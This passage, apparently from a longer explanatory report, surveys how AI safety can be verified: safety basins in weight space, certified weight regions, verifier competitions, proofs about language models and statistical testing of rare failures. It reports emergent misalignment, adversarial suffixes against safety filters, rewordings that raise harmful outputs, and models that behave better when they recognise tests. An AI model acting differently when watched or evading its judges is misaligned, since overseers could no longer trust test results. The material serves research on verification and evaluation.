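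Refusals are only one part of safe behaviour. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave almost none. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment. The fine-tuned model still refused most direct requests for harmful help, so it could have passed the test that Peng and colleagues used to map safety basins.

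### Random steps and directed steps

A model can keep working after large random changes to its weights and still be fragile under training, because its weights can move in so many directions. In a model with 7 billion weights, a random step is spread over 7 billion directions, so its typical component along any one of them is 1/√7,000,000,000, or about 1/84,000, of the step's length.

Unsafe weights can lie very close to a trained model even when almost all the weight space around it is safe. For example, a model might become unsafe once its weights move by 0.1% of their norm along one harmful direction. A random step of 25% of the norm typically moves the weights only 0.0003% in that direction, less than 1/300 of the distance needed, and fewer than one in 10^24,000 such steps would cross the boundary. Training that moves the weights straight along the harmful direction would cross it after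 1/250 of the length of the random step.

Having many harmful directions makes little difference if each has its own boundary. With a million such directions, a random step's largest component along any one of them is typically about 1/17,000 of the step's length.

Random steps still do harm eventually, since small effects add up. Suppose the damage to a model's refusals grows with the square of the distance moved, and only 1,000 of the 7 billion directions matter, all equally. On average, one seven-millionth of a random step's squared length lies along those 1,000 directions. A random step must therefore be √7,000,000, or about 2,600, times as long as a step along those directions to do the same damage, so the edge of the safety basin is that many times further away in a random direction.

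No one knows how many directions in a real model's weight space are harmful, but experiments can measure how steeply safety falls along a chosen direction. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) defines this steepness as the difference in a model's safety score between two nearby points on a line, divided by the distance between them. Peng and colleagues also had to choose their directions to plot the path of fine-tuning. They used the line from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones, because a random direction is almost at right angles to that path.

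The relevant distance depends on how the weights are changed. Rounding them to save memory is closer to a random step. Fine-tuning is a directed step, and an attacker who has the weights can search for the worst direction.

### Boxes of weights with a proof

Interval bounds can prove that every model in a region of weight space is safe, which testing sampled points can't do. The earlier gripper calculation passed a range of inputs through a network with fixed weights. The same arithmetic works when the weights also vary over ranges.

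Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, applied this to networks that have a probability distribution over their weights instead of a single setting. They ask how likely it is that a network drawn from the distribution meets its specification on every input in a stated region:

P_safe = Prob(for every input x in T, the output is in S).

Here T is the set of inputs and S the set of acceptable outputs. This probability equals the measure of the safe weights under the trained distribution. Computing it exactly is infeasible in general, so their method finds a lower bound:

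1. Draw one setting of the weights from the distribution.
2. Build a box around it by letting each weight vary within a range.
3. Push the box of weights and the region of inputs through the network together, which gives a range that must contain every output.
4. Keep the box if the whole range is acceptable.
5. Repeat many times, merge boxes that overlap, and add up their probabilities.

The gripper network's output stays within the limit of 1.5 on every input from −1 to 1, even if each of its four weights drifts by up to 0.2. If each weight independently follows a normal distribution centred on its trained value with a standard deviation of 0.1, the chance that all four stay within 0.2 of their trained values is 0.954⁴, or about 83%. At least about 83% of the networks drawn from this distribution are therefore safe on those inputs.

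Larger networks need much wider boxes to cover the same probability. With a million weights, a box extending two standard deviations either side of the mean in every weight has a probability of about 10 to the power −20,000. To reach 97%, the box would have to extend about five and a half standard deviations either side, and the interval bounds would have to hold over the whole box.

One of the networks that Wicker and colleagues certified issues warnings to aircraft about possible collisions. It has four inputs, 512 hidden neurons and nine possible outputs, and its specifications require it, for example, always to advise a descent in certain situations. Depending on the specification, they proved that at least 98% to 99.99% of the networks drawn from the distribution comply. Each proof took between half a minute and 12 minutes. A bell curve gives probability zero to any set of measure zero,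 so these results also prove that the safe weights have positive volume for this network and these specifications. (Yao's measure-zero theorem uses a different definition of safety, based on the distance between the inputs and the network's decision boundary.)

Their other main test used handwritten digits. They tested a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each on 100 images. For more than half of the images, they proved that at least 90% of the drawn networks keep the same label when the pixels change by at most 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is less than one grey level in an ordinary digital image, so the guarantee is very narrow.

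A low bound from this method may mean that many weights are unsafe or only that the boxes missed many safe ones. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) addresses this by also finding boxes of weights that provably violate the specification. Their total probability limits how high P_safe can be.

### Updates that stay inside a box

Developers often change a model after releasing it, and each change could invalidate earlier checks. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, propose certifying a box around the trained weights in advance, which gives each weight an allowed range. Every setting in the box must meet a performance requirement on the original task. The developer can then use any training method and any data, as long as a final step moves any weight outside its range back to the nearest allowed value. If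 retraining raised one of the gripper's outgoing weights from 1 to 1.5, this step would set it to 1.2, the top of its range, and nobody would need to verify the gripper again.

To find a box, the program widens the ranges while penalising any box whose guaranteed accuracy falls below the requirement. The boxes with the largest volume weren't the most useful, because the program tended to widen the ranges of weights that hardly affected the output and leave almost no room for the weights that a new task needed. In one experiment with handwritten digits, a model confined to an ordinary box reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. Using sample data from that task to decide where the box needed room, and freezing 82.5% of the weights, raised the average accuracy to 73%.

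| Source | Network | Weights in the certified region | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wicker and colleagues | Aircraft warnings, 512 hidden neurons | All | Four specifications, each with probability of at least 98% |
| Wicker and colleagues | Handwritten digits, two layers of 256 neurons | All | Stable labels with probability above 90%, for over half of 100 images |
| Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues | Handwritten digits, two convolutional layers and one dense layer | All | Minimum accuracy on earlier tasks |
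| Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues | Photographs of objects, ResNet18 | Final classifier only | Minimum accuracy on earlier tasks |
| Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues | Hate speech and sentiment, using text representations from language models | Final classifier only | Minimum accuracy on the original dataset |

The last row involves language models, but their weights stay frozen, and the certificate covers only a small classifier that takes their output as input. Interval bounds get looser as they pass through more layers, so a certificate for a deep network allows almost no change to the weights in the early layers.

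The guarantee from Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues is also weaker than safety on every input, because it covers only average accuracy on examples drawn from the same source as the original data. Since they can check only a finite sample, they subtract a margin for sampling error. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is about 4 percentage points, and it is valid only if those examples were not used to choose the box. A hate speech classifier with a guaranteed accuracy of 90% may still be wrong on one comment in ten, and the guarantee doesn't limit which comments those are.

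### The volume of weights that behave alike

A certified box covers only part of the safe region. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the size of the whole neighbourhood in which networks behave like a given trained one. A network is in the neighbourhood if the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its predictions and the original's averages less than 0.01 nats on sample data. Every network on the straight line between the two in weight space must also stay within that limit.

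One method for estimating the volume of the neighbourhood where a model's predictions stay close to those of the trained model is to pick random directions from the trained weights and search along each for the distance r at which the predictions differ by too much. In n dimensions, the volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ over all directions. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, the estimated chance that random starting weights fall in this neighbourhood is about 1 in 10 to the power 360 million. That is the same probability as if each weight independently had about a 1 in 400 billion chance of falling in the required range.

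This estimate is very uncertain. With n at 31 million, a direction in which the neighbourhood extends 1% further contributes about 10^134,000 times as much to the estimated volume. A sample of 1,000 directions will almost certainly miss the longest ones, so the simplest version of the method usually gives a volume millions of orders of magnitude too small. Scherlis and Belrose improve it by sampling more often in directions where behaviour changes slowly, but they don't know how close their figure is to the true volume, which is probably larger.

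Ordinary volume doesn't always work as a measure of the safe region around a trained model. In one small digit classifier, some pixels were never used in the test images, so the weights attached to them could take any value without affecting the results. This gave the region infinite volume, so its size was measured instead by the probability that weights drawn from the starting distribution would fall inside it.

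The figure for Pythia measures how much of the surrounding weight space behaves similarly, not how much is safe. An unsafe model has a neighbourhood too, and many safe models behave differently enough to lie outside any given one. The volume tends to shrink during training as a network learns more, so a tiny volume is normal for a trained model. An image classifier with 3.4 million weights had a smaller neighbourhood when it was deliberately trained to do badly on new examples than when it was trained normally. This fits the evidence that networks favour simple functions, but it isn't a test of goals or deception.

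A model can have a wide safety basin that still fills a minute share of weight space. If a model with 7 billion weights stayed safe under any change of up to 25% of its weight norm, which is far more than any experiment has shown, the weight settings within that range would form a ball. Its radius would be a quarter of that of the ball centered at zero that reaches the model. Each dimension reduces the smaller ball's share of the larger ball's volume by a factor of four, so it would fill only about 1 part in 10 to the power 4.2 billion.

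To judge whether training finds safe models, it would be more useful to know what share of starting weights lead to a given behaviour after training. Scherlis and Belrose suggest estimating this in future work.

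## What verification tools have proved about real networks

The hardness theorems concern the worst network in a class, but most verification tools check one trained network at a time. These tools can now prove that some networks with millions of weights meet specific requirements, although the requirements are usually narrow.

### Bounding first, then splitting

The strongest tools combine bound propagation, of which interval bounds are the simplest kind, with branch and bound, which divides the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. Suppose a second gripper reads two sensors, a and b, each between −1 and 1, and applies the force

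y = max(0, a + b) + a − b.

The requirement is that y never exceeds 2.5. A verifier could prove it like this:

1. Try interval bounds. The sum a + b lies between −2 and 2, so the neuron's output lies between 0 and 2. The difference a − b is at most 2, which gives an upper bound of 4. This is too high.
2. Try linear bounds. For z between −2 and 2, max(0, z) never rises above the straight line z/2 + 1. Putting a + b in place of z gives y ≤ 1 + 1.5a − 0.5b, which is at most 3. This is better, because the formula keeps track of how both parts of y depend on the same sensors, but it is still too high.
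3. Check whether the fault is real. The bound reaches 3 at a = 1, b = −1. Running the network there gives a force of only 2, so this input doesn't violate the requirement.
4. Split the neuron into its two cases. If it is on, y = (a + b) + a − b = 2a, which is at most 2. If it is off, y = a − b, which is also at most 2.

The neuron must be either on or off, so the force never exceeds 2 and the proof is complete.

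Some tools use zonotopes instead of intervals, as *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) does. Zonotopes are symmetrical shapes with slanted sides that represent how several quantities vary together. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that such shapes can be far too loose, but says the approach works well in practice.

In a larger network, the tool splits one neuron into its on and off cases, recomputes the bounds for each, and splits again only where the bounds are still too loose to prove the property. A neuron that stays on, or stays off, over the whole input range is linear there and needs no splitting. The difficulty therefore depends less on the number of weights than on how many neurons can switch.

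The difficulty of verification can differ even between two networks with the same policy. A neuron that is always on passes its input z through unchanged. Replacing it with max(0, z − c) − max(0, c − z) + c still gives z, but if c lies within the range of z, the new version has two neurons that can switch between on and off. A program called Relusplitter uses this kind of rewriting to turn easy test problems into harder ones.

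### From aircraft warnings to photographs

Reluplex, the 2017 tool that came with the NP-completeness proof, checked 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons, five inputs describing the positions and movements of the aircraft, and five possible pieces of advice. Runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

The same networks are now a standard test in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers that began in 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved the requirement in 139 cases and found an input that violates it in the other 47.

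α,β-CROWN, developed mainly at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, won in 2026. It improves on the method above by adjusting the slopes of the lines to tighten the bounds and by feeding the condition from each split back into the calculation. It also won in 2025. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that its developers had added a way to discard parts of the problem already proved safe. This more than halved the running time on some controller problems.

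In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main set, or 94%. It proved that the requirement held in 1,982 and found a violation in 1,182. The table shows its results on six of the 24 groups of problems.

| Task | Weights per network | Time limit per problem | Proved | Violation found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advice | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
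| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small photographs, vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, weights of mostly +1 or −1 | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Large photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

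VGGNet-16, the largest network in the table, was easier to verify than the transformers, which have less than a thousandth as many weights. Some of the VGGNet-16 problems let only a single pixel vary, which probably leaves most of its neurons unable to switch between active and inactive. Transformers multiply varying quantities together, which loosens their bounds in ways that splitting ReLU neurons can't fix. The two transformers were deliberately simplified, with two or three layers, and classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

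The overall 94% figure doesn't estimate how often verification would succeed on a typical network. The participants voted on which groups of problems to include in the main set, and the people who proposed the problems often removed the easy ones. For example, the set with 100 classes excludes images that a basic version of CROWN could verify. The figure also depends on how the networks were trained. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained six image classifiers with a method that makes networks easier to verify, then ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems. It left about 5% unsolved after 1,000 seconds each. One of the six classifiers was right on 57% of ordinary images, but the verifier could prove that its answer was both right and stable under small changes for only 35%.

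One group of problems resembles the constructions in the hardness proofs. Each of its 100 networks encodes a random logical formula with 2 to 100 variables, and finding a violation means finding values that make the formula true. Four tools solved all 100, but modern logic solvers can easily solve random formulas of this size.

### Errors in the verifiers

A verifier is a large program and can have bugs. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, but the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If a tool finds a violation, it can supply the offending input, which anyone can check by running the network. There is no comparable check for a "safe" answer, so the organisers notice that it is wrong only if another tool finds a violation.

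So a tool can get full marks without proving anything. SobolBox samples many inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs, and answers "safe" if none of them violates the requirement. Its developer describes these answers as unsound. It still gave the same answers as the leading verifiers on 60 problems about a controller for taxiing aircraft, because the requirement held in 59 of them and the one violation was easy to find. On another set of problems, about generated images, it was penalised twice.

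The transformer problems have a similar weakness. The people who proposed them had tried to remove every image with a violation, so a program that always answered "safe" would have scored 200 out of 200. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, compared with α,β-CROWN's 123, but it gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere in the competition.

One set of 60 problems tests for such errors by including violations that its designers hid from the usual search methods. α,β-CROWN proved 14 of the problems safe, found violations in 45 and received one penalty, its only one in the main competition. A penalty can be for a false "safe" or a faulty counterexample, so the number of penalties may exceed the number of false proofs.

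Rounding is also a problem. For counterexamples very close to the limit, the 2026 rules allow an output error of 0.0001 without a penalty, but such a counterexample can't be used to prove another tool wrong. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require tools to support every "safe" answer with a proof that a separate program can check. Verifiers for ordinary software are ahead in providing evidence that can be checked. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) reports on the 15th competition for these verifiers, which also evaluates separate programs that validate the verifiers' evidence.

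### Proofs about language models

Jason Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to shorten proofs of a model's performance by first working out how the model does its task. (Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a trained network.) They trained 151 very small transformers to pick the largest number in a short list. There are about 16.8 million possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, and running such a model on all of them proves how accurate it is.

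A shorter proof uses the fact that the model attends most to the largest number and then copies it. The prover can bound how much more the model attends to larger numbers than to smaller ones, and how reliably it copies each number, without running the model on every list. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies of this kind. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, but proofs based on a more faithful account of the model's workings gave stronger ones. The main obstacle was small irregularities in the weights with no apparent pattern. The prover must assume the worst case for each irregularity, and these worst cases add up even if the actual effects would mostly cancel.

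Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran about three times faster than checking every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. The task has only 14,400 possible inputs, so the speedup matters mainly as a test of the method.

A newer approach works on real language models but proves much less about each one. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes a finding about how part of a model treats one input and tries to prove that it also holds for every nearby input. The method produced proofs for attention in the first two layers of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 (124 million weights, 12 layers) and some for the second layer of GPT-2 medium (about 350 million weights, 24 layers). The tests covered a few hundred attention patterns from three to five text samples.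 GPT-2 medium is among the largest language models for which anyone has proved a property by calculating through the weights, but these proofs guarantee nothing about what the model writes.

A proof can cover a much larger model if it treats the model as a black box. Aounon Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, studied attackers who add a string of tokens to the end of a harmful request to get it past a safety filter. Their defence has three steps:

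1. Make copies of the prompt with the last token removed, the last two removed, and so on up to the last 20.
2. Run the filter on the full prompt and on every copy.
3. Block the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

One defence runs a filter on a prompt and on copies with up to 20 tokens removed from the end, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the copies is the original request, so the defence blocks the attack whenever the filter would have flagged that request on its own. Llama 2, used as the filter, flagged 92% of the harmful requests in the test. The smallest Llama 2 model has 7 billion weights and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10⁹⁰ different endings of 20 tokens, and a proof of a few lines covers them all. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request,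 and the defence also blocked about 6% of harmless prompts.

So how large a model can be verified depends mostly on the property being checked. Restricting a model's output to a fixed list of commands works for a model of any size, as does capping the gripper's force.

Some cryptographic proofs establish which language model produced an output. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes zkGPT, a system that takes under 25 seconds to prove that a given output came from running GPT-2. Such a proof would let a customer confirm that a company used the model it promised, but the proof would be equally valid if the output were harmful.

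### Requirements that nobody can write down

Image verification usually uses a simple requirement, that the network's answer to a given photograph stay the same for every image in which no colour value differs from the original by more than ε. Mathematicians call this set of images a norm ball. The small photographs in the transformer problems have 3,072 colour values, and ε is one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Each value can therefore go down by one, stay the same or go up by one, so a single proof covers up to 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, images.

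But there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of that size, so the proof covers about one in 10⁵⁹³². Most of the rest are meaningless noise that no one needs to verify. The bigger gap is that no formula describes the images people do care about, such as every photograph of a given stop sign in rain, at dusk or partly hidden. Researchers have tried to get closer to these images. One group of 100 competition problems describes what a camera would record if it moved inside a room, and α,β-CROWN solved 99 of them. However, the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

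The gap is smaller for controllers with a few physical inputs. The ACAS Xu requirements cover whole regions of distances, angles and speeds, and another group of problems concerns safety over a controller's entire range of states. An engineer can say what each input means and which combinations matter.

Language is harder. The sentence classifiers in the competition decide, for instance, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. To describe all the ways of asking, the researchers generated variations of a sentence, turned each into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contains them. The verifier then checks every point in the box. The leading tools found a violation in 662 of the 1,080 boxes, but a violating point may not correspond to any sentence a person could type, and a real paraphrase may fall outside a box that the verifier has proved safe. The proofs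 and counterexamples are correct for the boxes, but how much they show about the classifier's handling of real questions depends on how well the boxes match the questions' meaning.

No one has even a rough equivalent of these boxes for "causes no harm". Großmann gives the example of an AI system that helps a pharmaceutical company improve how a protein binds to its target. This is harmless as far as anyone knows, but a pathogen that relies on a similar interaction may appear later, or may already exist unnoticed. Whether the help was safe then depends on facts nobody had when the system gave it. He also argues that one shouldn't call a system misaligned merely because its actions turned out badly, since the standard has to be fixed in advance to be testable. A specification fixes the standard in advance, but it leaves out what its writers didn't know.

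Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, claims to prove that no specification can fully capture a concept like harm. Let O be what is actually harmful and I be the specification. The entropy H(O) is the uncertainty about O in bits, and the mutual information I(O; I) is how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that I(O; I) is less than H(O) whenever harm is ambiguous or depends on context.

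The two quantities differ by exactly the uncertainty about harm that remains once one knows the specification. The theorem is therefore true if some uncertainty always remains, but that is the point in dispute. In general, I(O; I) can't be greater than H(O), but it can equal it. For example, if every object carried a label with its breaking force, a rule that used the label could remove all the uncertainty about which forces break it.

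An incomplete specification can also be safe. Suppose half of all objects break at a force of 1.6 and the other half at 2.4, and a gripper can't tell which is which. The rule "never exceed 1.5" keeps the gripper from breaking anything, but it contains no information about which kind of object the gripper is holding, so Young's proposed measure of alignment, I(O; I)/H(O), is zero. Young's practical proposal applies the same idea by setting physical limits on a machine's speed, force and reach that hold whatever its software does. Such limits are hard to find for harms that don't depend on force or speed, like bad medical advice.

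### Guarantees through a model of the world

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, proposed a more ambitious use of proofs in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They want powerful AI systems to run only on hardware that requires a proof that the software meets stated safety requirements. The AI itself could find the proof. Finding a proof can be hard, but a short program can check one, so people wouldn't have to trust or understand the system that found it. Even a system much more intelligent than its overseers couldn't produce a valid proof of a false statement.

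*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be probabilistic, such as a limit on the chance of an accident.

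For example, a warehouse robot might have to stop within 1 metre after detecting a person. In the world model, the robot reacts within 0.1 seconds and then slows by at least 3 metres per second every second. At a speed of v metres per second, it needs at most 0.1v + v²/6 metres to stop. At 2 metres per second this comes to 0.87 metres, so a controller that caps the speed at 2 metres per second satisfies the specification. The proof covers every route the robot might take, whether a person, a neural network or a much more capable AI chooses it.

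Now suppose somebody spills oil and the robot can slow by only 2 metres per second every second. It needs 1.2 metres to stop and may hit the person. The arithmetic in the proof was correct, but it relied on a world model that assumed stronger braking.

Andrew Dickson made this his main criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that no complete set of symbolic rules exists for physics, chemistry or biology as they operate in the real world. He also argues that the threats people worry about most involve systems too complex to model, such as human bodies and societies, and that even with a good model, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. He thinks AI is unlikely to remove these obstacles soon enough to help. Finally, a proof about a machine's design doesn't show that a particular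 machine follows the design, so someone still has to inspect it.

Supporters of the approach reasonably reply to the first objection that engineers rarely need an exact model, because they can use a cautious one. If the robot's designer assumes that braking may slow it by as little as 1 metre per second every second, a speed limit of 1.3 metres per second lets it stop in time, on oil as well as on a dry floor. The robot becomes slower, but the designer doesn't need to model how oil affects braking. Control engineers also use monitors that hand control to a simple backup system when measurements fall outside the model's allowed range.

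The same answer works for some biological risks. Proving that a new DNA sequence can't harm anyone would require a model of the human body far beyond anything available, but one need only verify a DNA synthesiser's software and lock to prove that it makes only approved sequences. This second proof is less useful, since scientists often want new sequences and someone has to decide which ones to approve. For Großmann's protein, that decision could be reasonable at the time and wrong later.

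The inspection objection has been answered less fully. Tamper-resistant chips can block unapproved software, and proofs like zkGPT's can show which model produced an output. Neither shows that a sensor is pointing the right way or that nobody has built a second machine without such a chip. Dickson's objection about complexity is strongest for persuasion and social influence, where even a cautious model is hard to state. For example, a rule against every message that could manipulate someone would forbid most conversation.

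The robot and synthesiser examples suggest that the approach is practical when a few measurable limits are enough to prevent the harm and people accept the drawbacks of those limits. It can't yet be used to prove that a general-purpose assistant is safe, and Dalrymple and colleagues present it as a research programme rather than a finished method.

### Checking what the AI produces

If an AI system writes a program, one can verify the program without verifying the system's weights. This extends a 1990s idea called proof-carrying code, in which an untrusted supplier sends software with a proof of its safety, and the recipient runs it only if the proof is valid. The recipient rejects some safe programs, as operating systems that use eBPF do.

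Writing proofs used to take too much work for most software to be verified. Gerwin Klein and colleagues spent about 20 person-years verifying the 8,700 lines of code in the seL4 operating system kernel in 2009, including the time spent building tools. Language models are now reducing this work. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave models formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language in which an automatic solver fills in much of the proof, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. On an earlier set of Dafny tasks, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

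Writing a specification is a separate skill from writing code or proofs. *VERINA* (Zhe Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 189 programming tasks in Lean. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was given one attempt at each and wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks, an adequate specification for 51.0%, and a valid proof for only 3.6%. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are probably out of date. A more lasting difference is that a proof checker immediately rejects a bad proof but accepts a valid proof of the wrong specification.

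Suppose a bank asks for a payment program with a proof that no account ever falls below zero. A program that never pays anyone satisfies this requirement. So does one that sends every payment to the wrong person, as long as the payer has enough money. The bank also has to require that each payment reaches the named recipient, that the amounts match, that nobody pays twice, and so on. Each added requirement rules out some bad programs, but a checker can't tell the bank which requirements are missing.

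The approach also extends to actions and plans. In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich et al., 2025), a language model writes a small program that checks each action before an agent carries it out and decides whether to allow it. Before the program is used, a verifier proves that it meets a formal specification. But the specification comes from a request in ordinary language, and the proof doesn't show that the specification captures what the user meant.

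AI can also help build verifiers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, wrote most of Vibecheck, which came second in VNN-COMP 2026. Two researchers at Stony Brook University directed the work over two months. Vibecheck solved 3,108 of the 3,373 main problems, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and received no penalties. Nobody has proved that Vibecheck is correct, so its "safe" answers deserve the same caution as those of any other unverified tool. If it produced proofs that a small, trusted program could check, users could rely on the checked answers no matter who or what had written the tool.

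Tools that make proofs easier to produce therefore make it realistic to require proofs in more places, such as for encryption software, access controls and the limits on a robot's movements. They may also help verifiers with large networks by finding better bounds or better choices of which neuron to split. They can't supply a short proof where none exists, and they don't reduce the work of deciding what to prove. Most of what a language model produces is also neither a program nor a plan with measurable effects. An assistant asked for a program to calculate drug doses can attach a proof that the program never returns a dose above a stated maximum, but there is no comparable statement to prove when a user asks whether to stop taking the drug.

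## What testing and incidents show about rare failures

When nobody can prove that a system is safe, developers can still run it many times and count the failures to put an upper limit on the failure rate. More trials can support a lower limit, but the limit is meaningful only to the extent that the trials resemble real use.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability ε on each trial, independently of the other trials. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−εn) when ε is small. This equals 5% when εn is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. A system with a failure rate above 3/n therefore has less than a 5% chance of getting through n trials without failing. After n trials with no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

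A tester needs 3 billion trials without a failure to show that a failure rate is below 10⁻⁹, the tolerance that Yao expects society to demand. At 1,000 decisions per second, the speed in Yao's example, that takes 35 days. That much testing would be enough if the trials were independent, matched deployment, and revealed every failure, though Yao calls this level of certainty "computationally, statistically, and physically impossible".

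A few failures don't ruin the test, but they lengthen it.

| Failures seen in n trials | 95% upper limit on the rate | Trials needed to show a rate below 10⁻⁹ | Time at 1,000 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 billion | 35 days |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 billion | 55 days |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6.3 billion | 73 days |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 7.8 billion | 90 days |

A developer who changes the system after a failure has to restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different system. Repeated restarts also weaken the evidence. If the changes do nothing and the true failure rate stays at 3/n, each new attempt has a 5% chance of completing n trials without a failure, so there is about an even chance that at least one of 14 attempts will pass.

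Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA analysed it in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Suppose a flight-control program must have at most a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing on a ten-hour flight. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes 30 billion failure-free hours of operation, or 3.4 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take about 340 years. Butler and Finelli concluded that testing could not measure reliability at this level.

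A system that makes 1,000 decisions per second collects trials much faster, but many of them may be near-copies. A tester learns little more from a thousand camera frames of the same empty road than from one. If each situation lasts ten seconds, 35 days of operation contain only about 300,000 situations, and a record with no failures shows only that the system fails in fewer than one situation in 100,000.

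### Trials that differ from real use

A limit on the failure rate in testing also implies a limit in deployment if the mix of inputs doesn't change too much. Suppose no input is more than k times as likely in deployment as it was in testing. The failure rate is the total probability of all the failing inputs, so it can grow by at most a factor of k. If k is 1,000, a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ in testing guarantees a rate below 10⁻⁶ in deployment. If people send inputs that the tests could never have included, no such k exists and the guarantee no longer holds.

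Rewording a request can greatly change the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated this probability for 309 harmful requests and 25 rewordings of each. Another model, Grok-3, wrote the rewordings without trying to trick the models being tested. For a request asking for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the rewording most likely to get a harmful answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from about one in 8 million to 28%. A tester who tried only the original wording would probably have judged both models safe.

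Rare failures can also depend on how a model chooses its words. Many tests have the model take the most likely token at each step, but deployed models usually choose partly at random, so the same request can get different answers. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests with no jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it took the most likely token each time. When it chose randomly and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

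These figures rely on another language model to judge which answers are harmful. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests, even if the tested model never gave a harmful answer. The result for Olmo suggests that the judge is more accurate than that. If its false alarms were spread evenly over requests and models, they could occur in at most about one in 50,000 answers, which is too few to explain the 74% for Llama.

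Judges can also miss failures. If a judge misses a random 20% of them, the number of clean trials needed to support a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ rises from 3 billion to 3.75 billion, a manageable increase. But if it always misses one type of failure, such as a subtle error in medical advice, no number of trials can bound how often that type occurs. Angell and colleagues point out that a capable misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that evades the judge.

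Clean trials also give a weaker limit on the failure rate if the model can recognise tests. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of them, only 30 million of 3 billion clean trials count, and the limit rises from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷. Großmann cites a 2026 experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues in which fine-tuning models on descriptions of evaluation procedures made them refuse more harmful prompts on safety benchmarks. Training on text about testing can therefore raise a model's test scores, which may make it look safer than it is in use.

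### Failures close to almost every input

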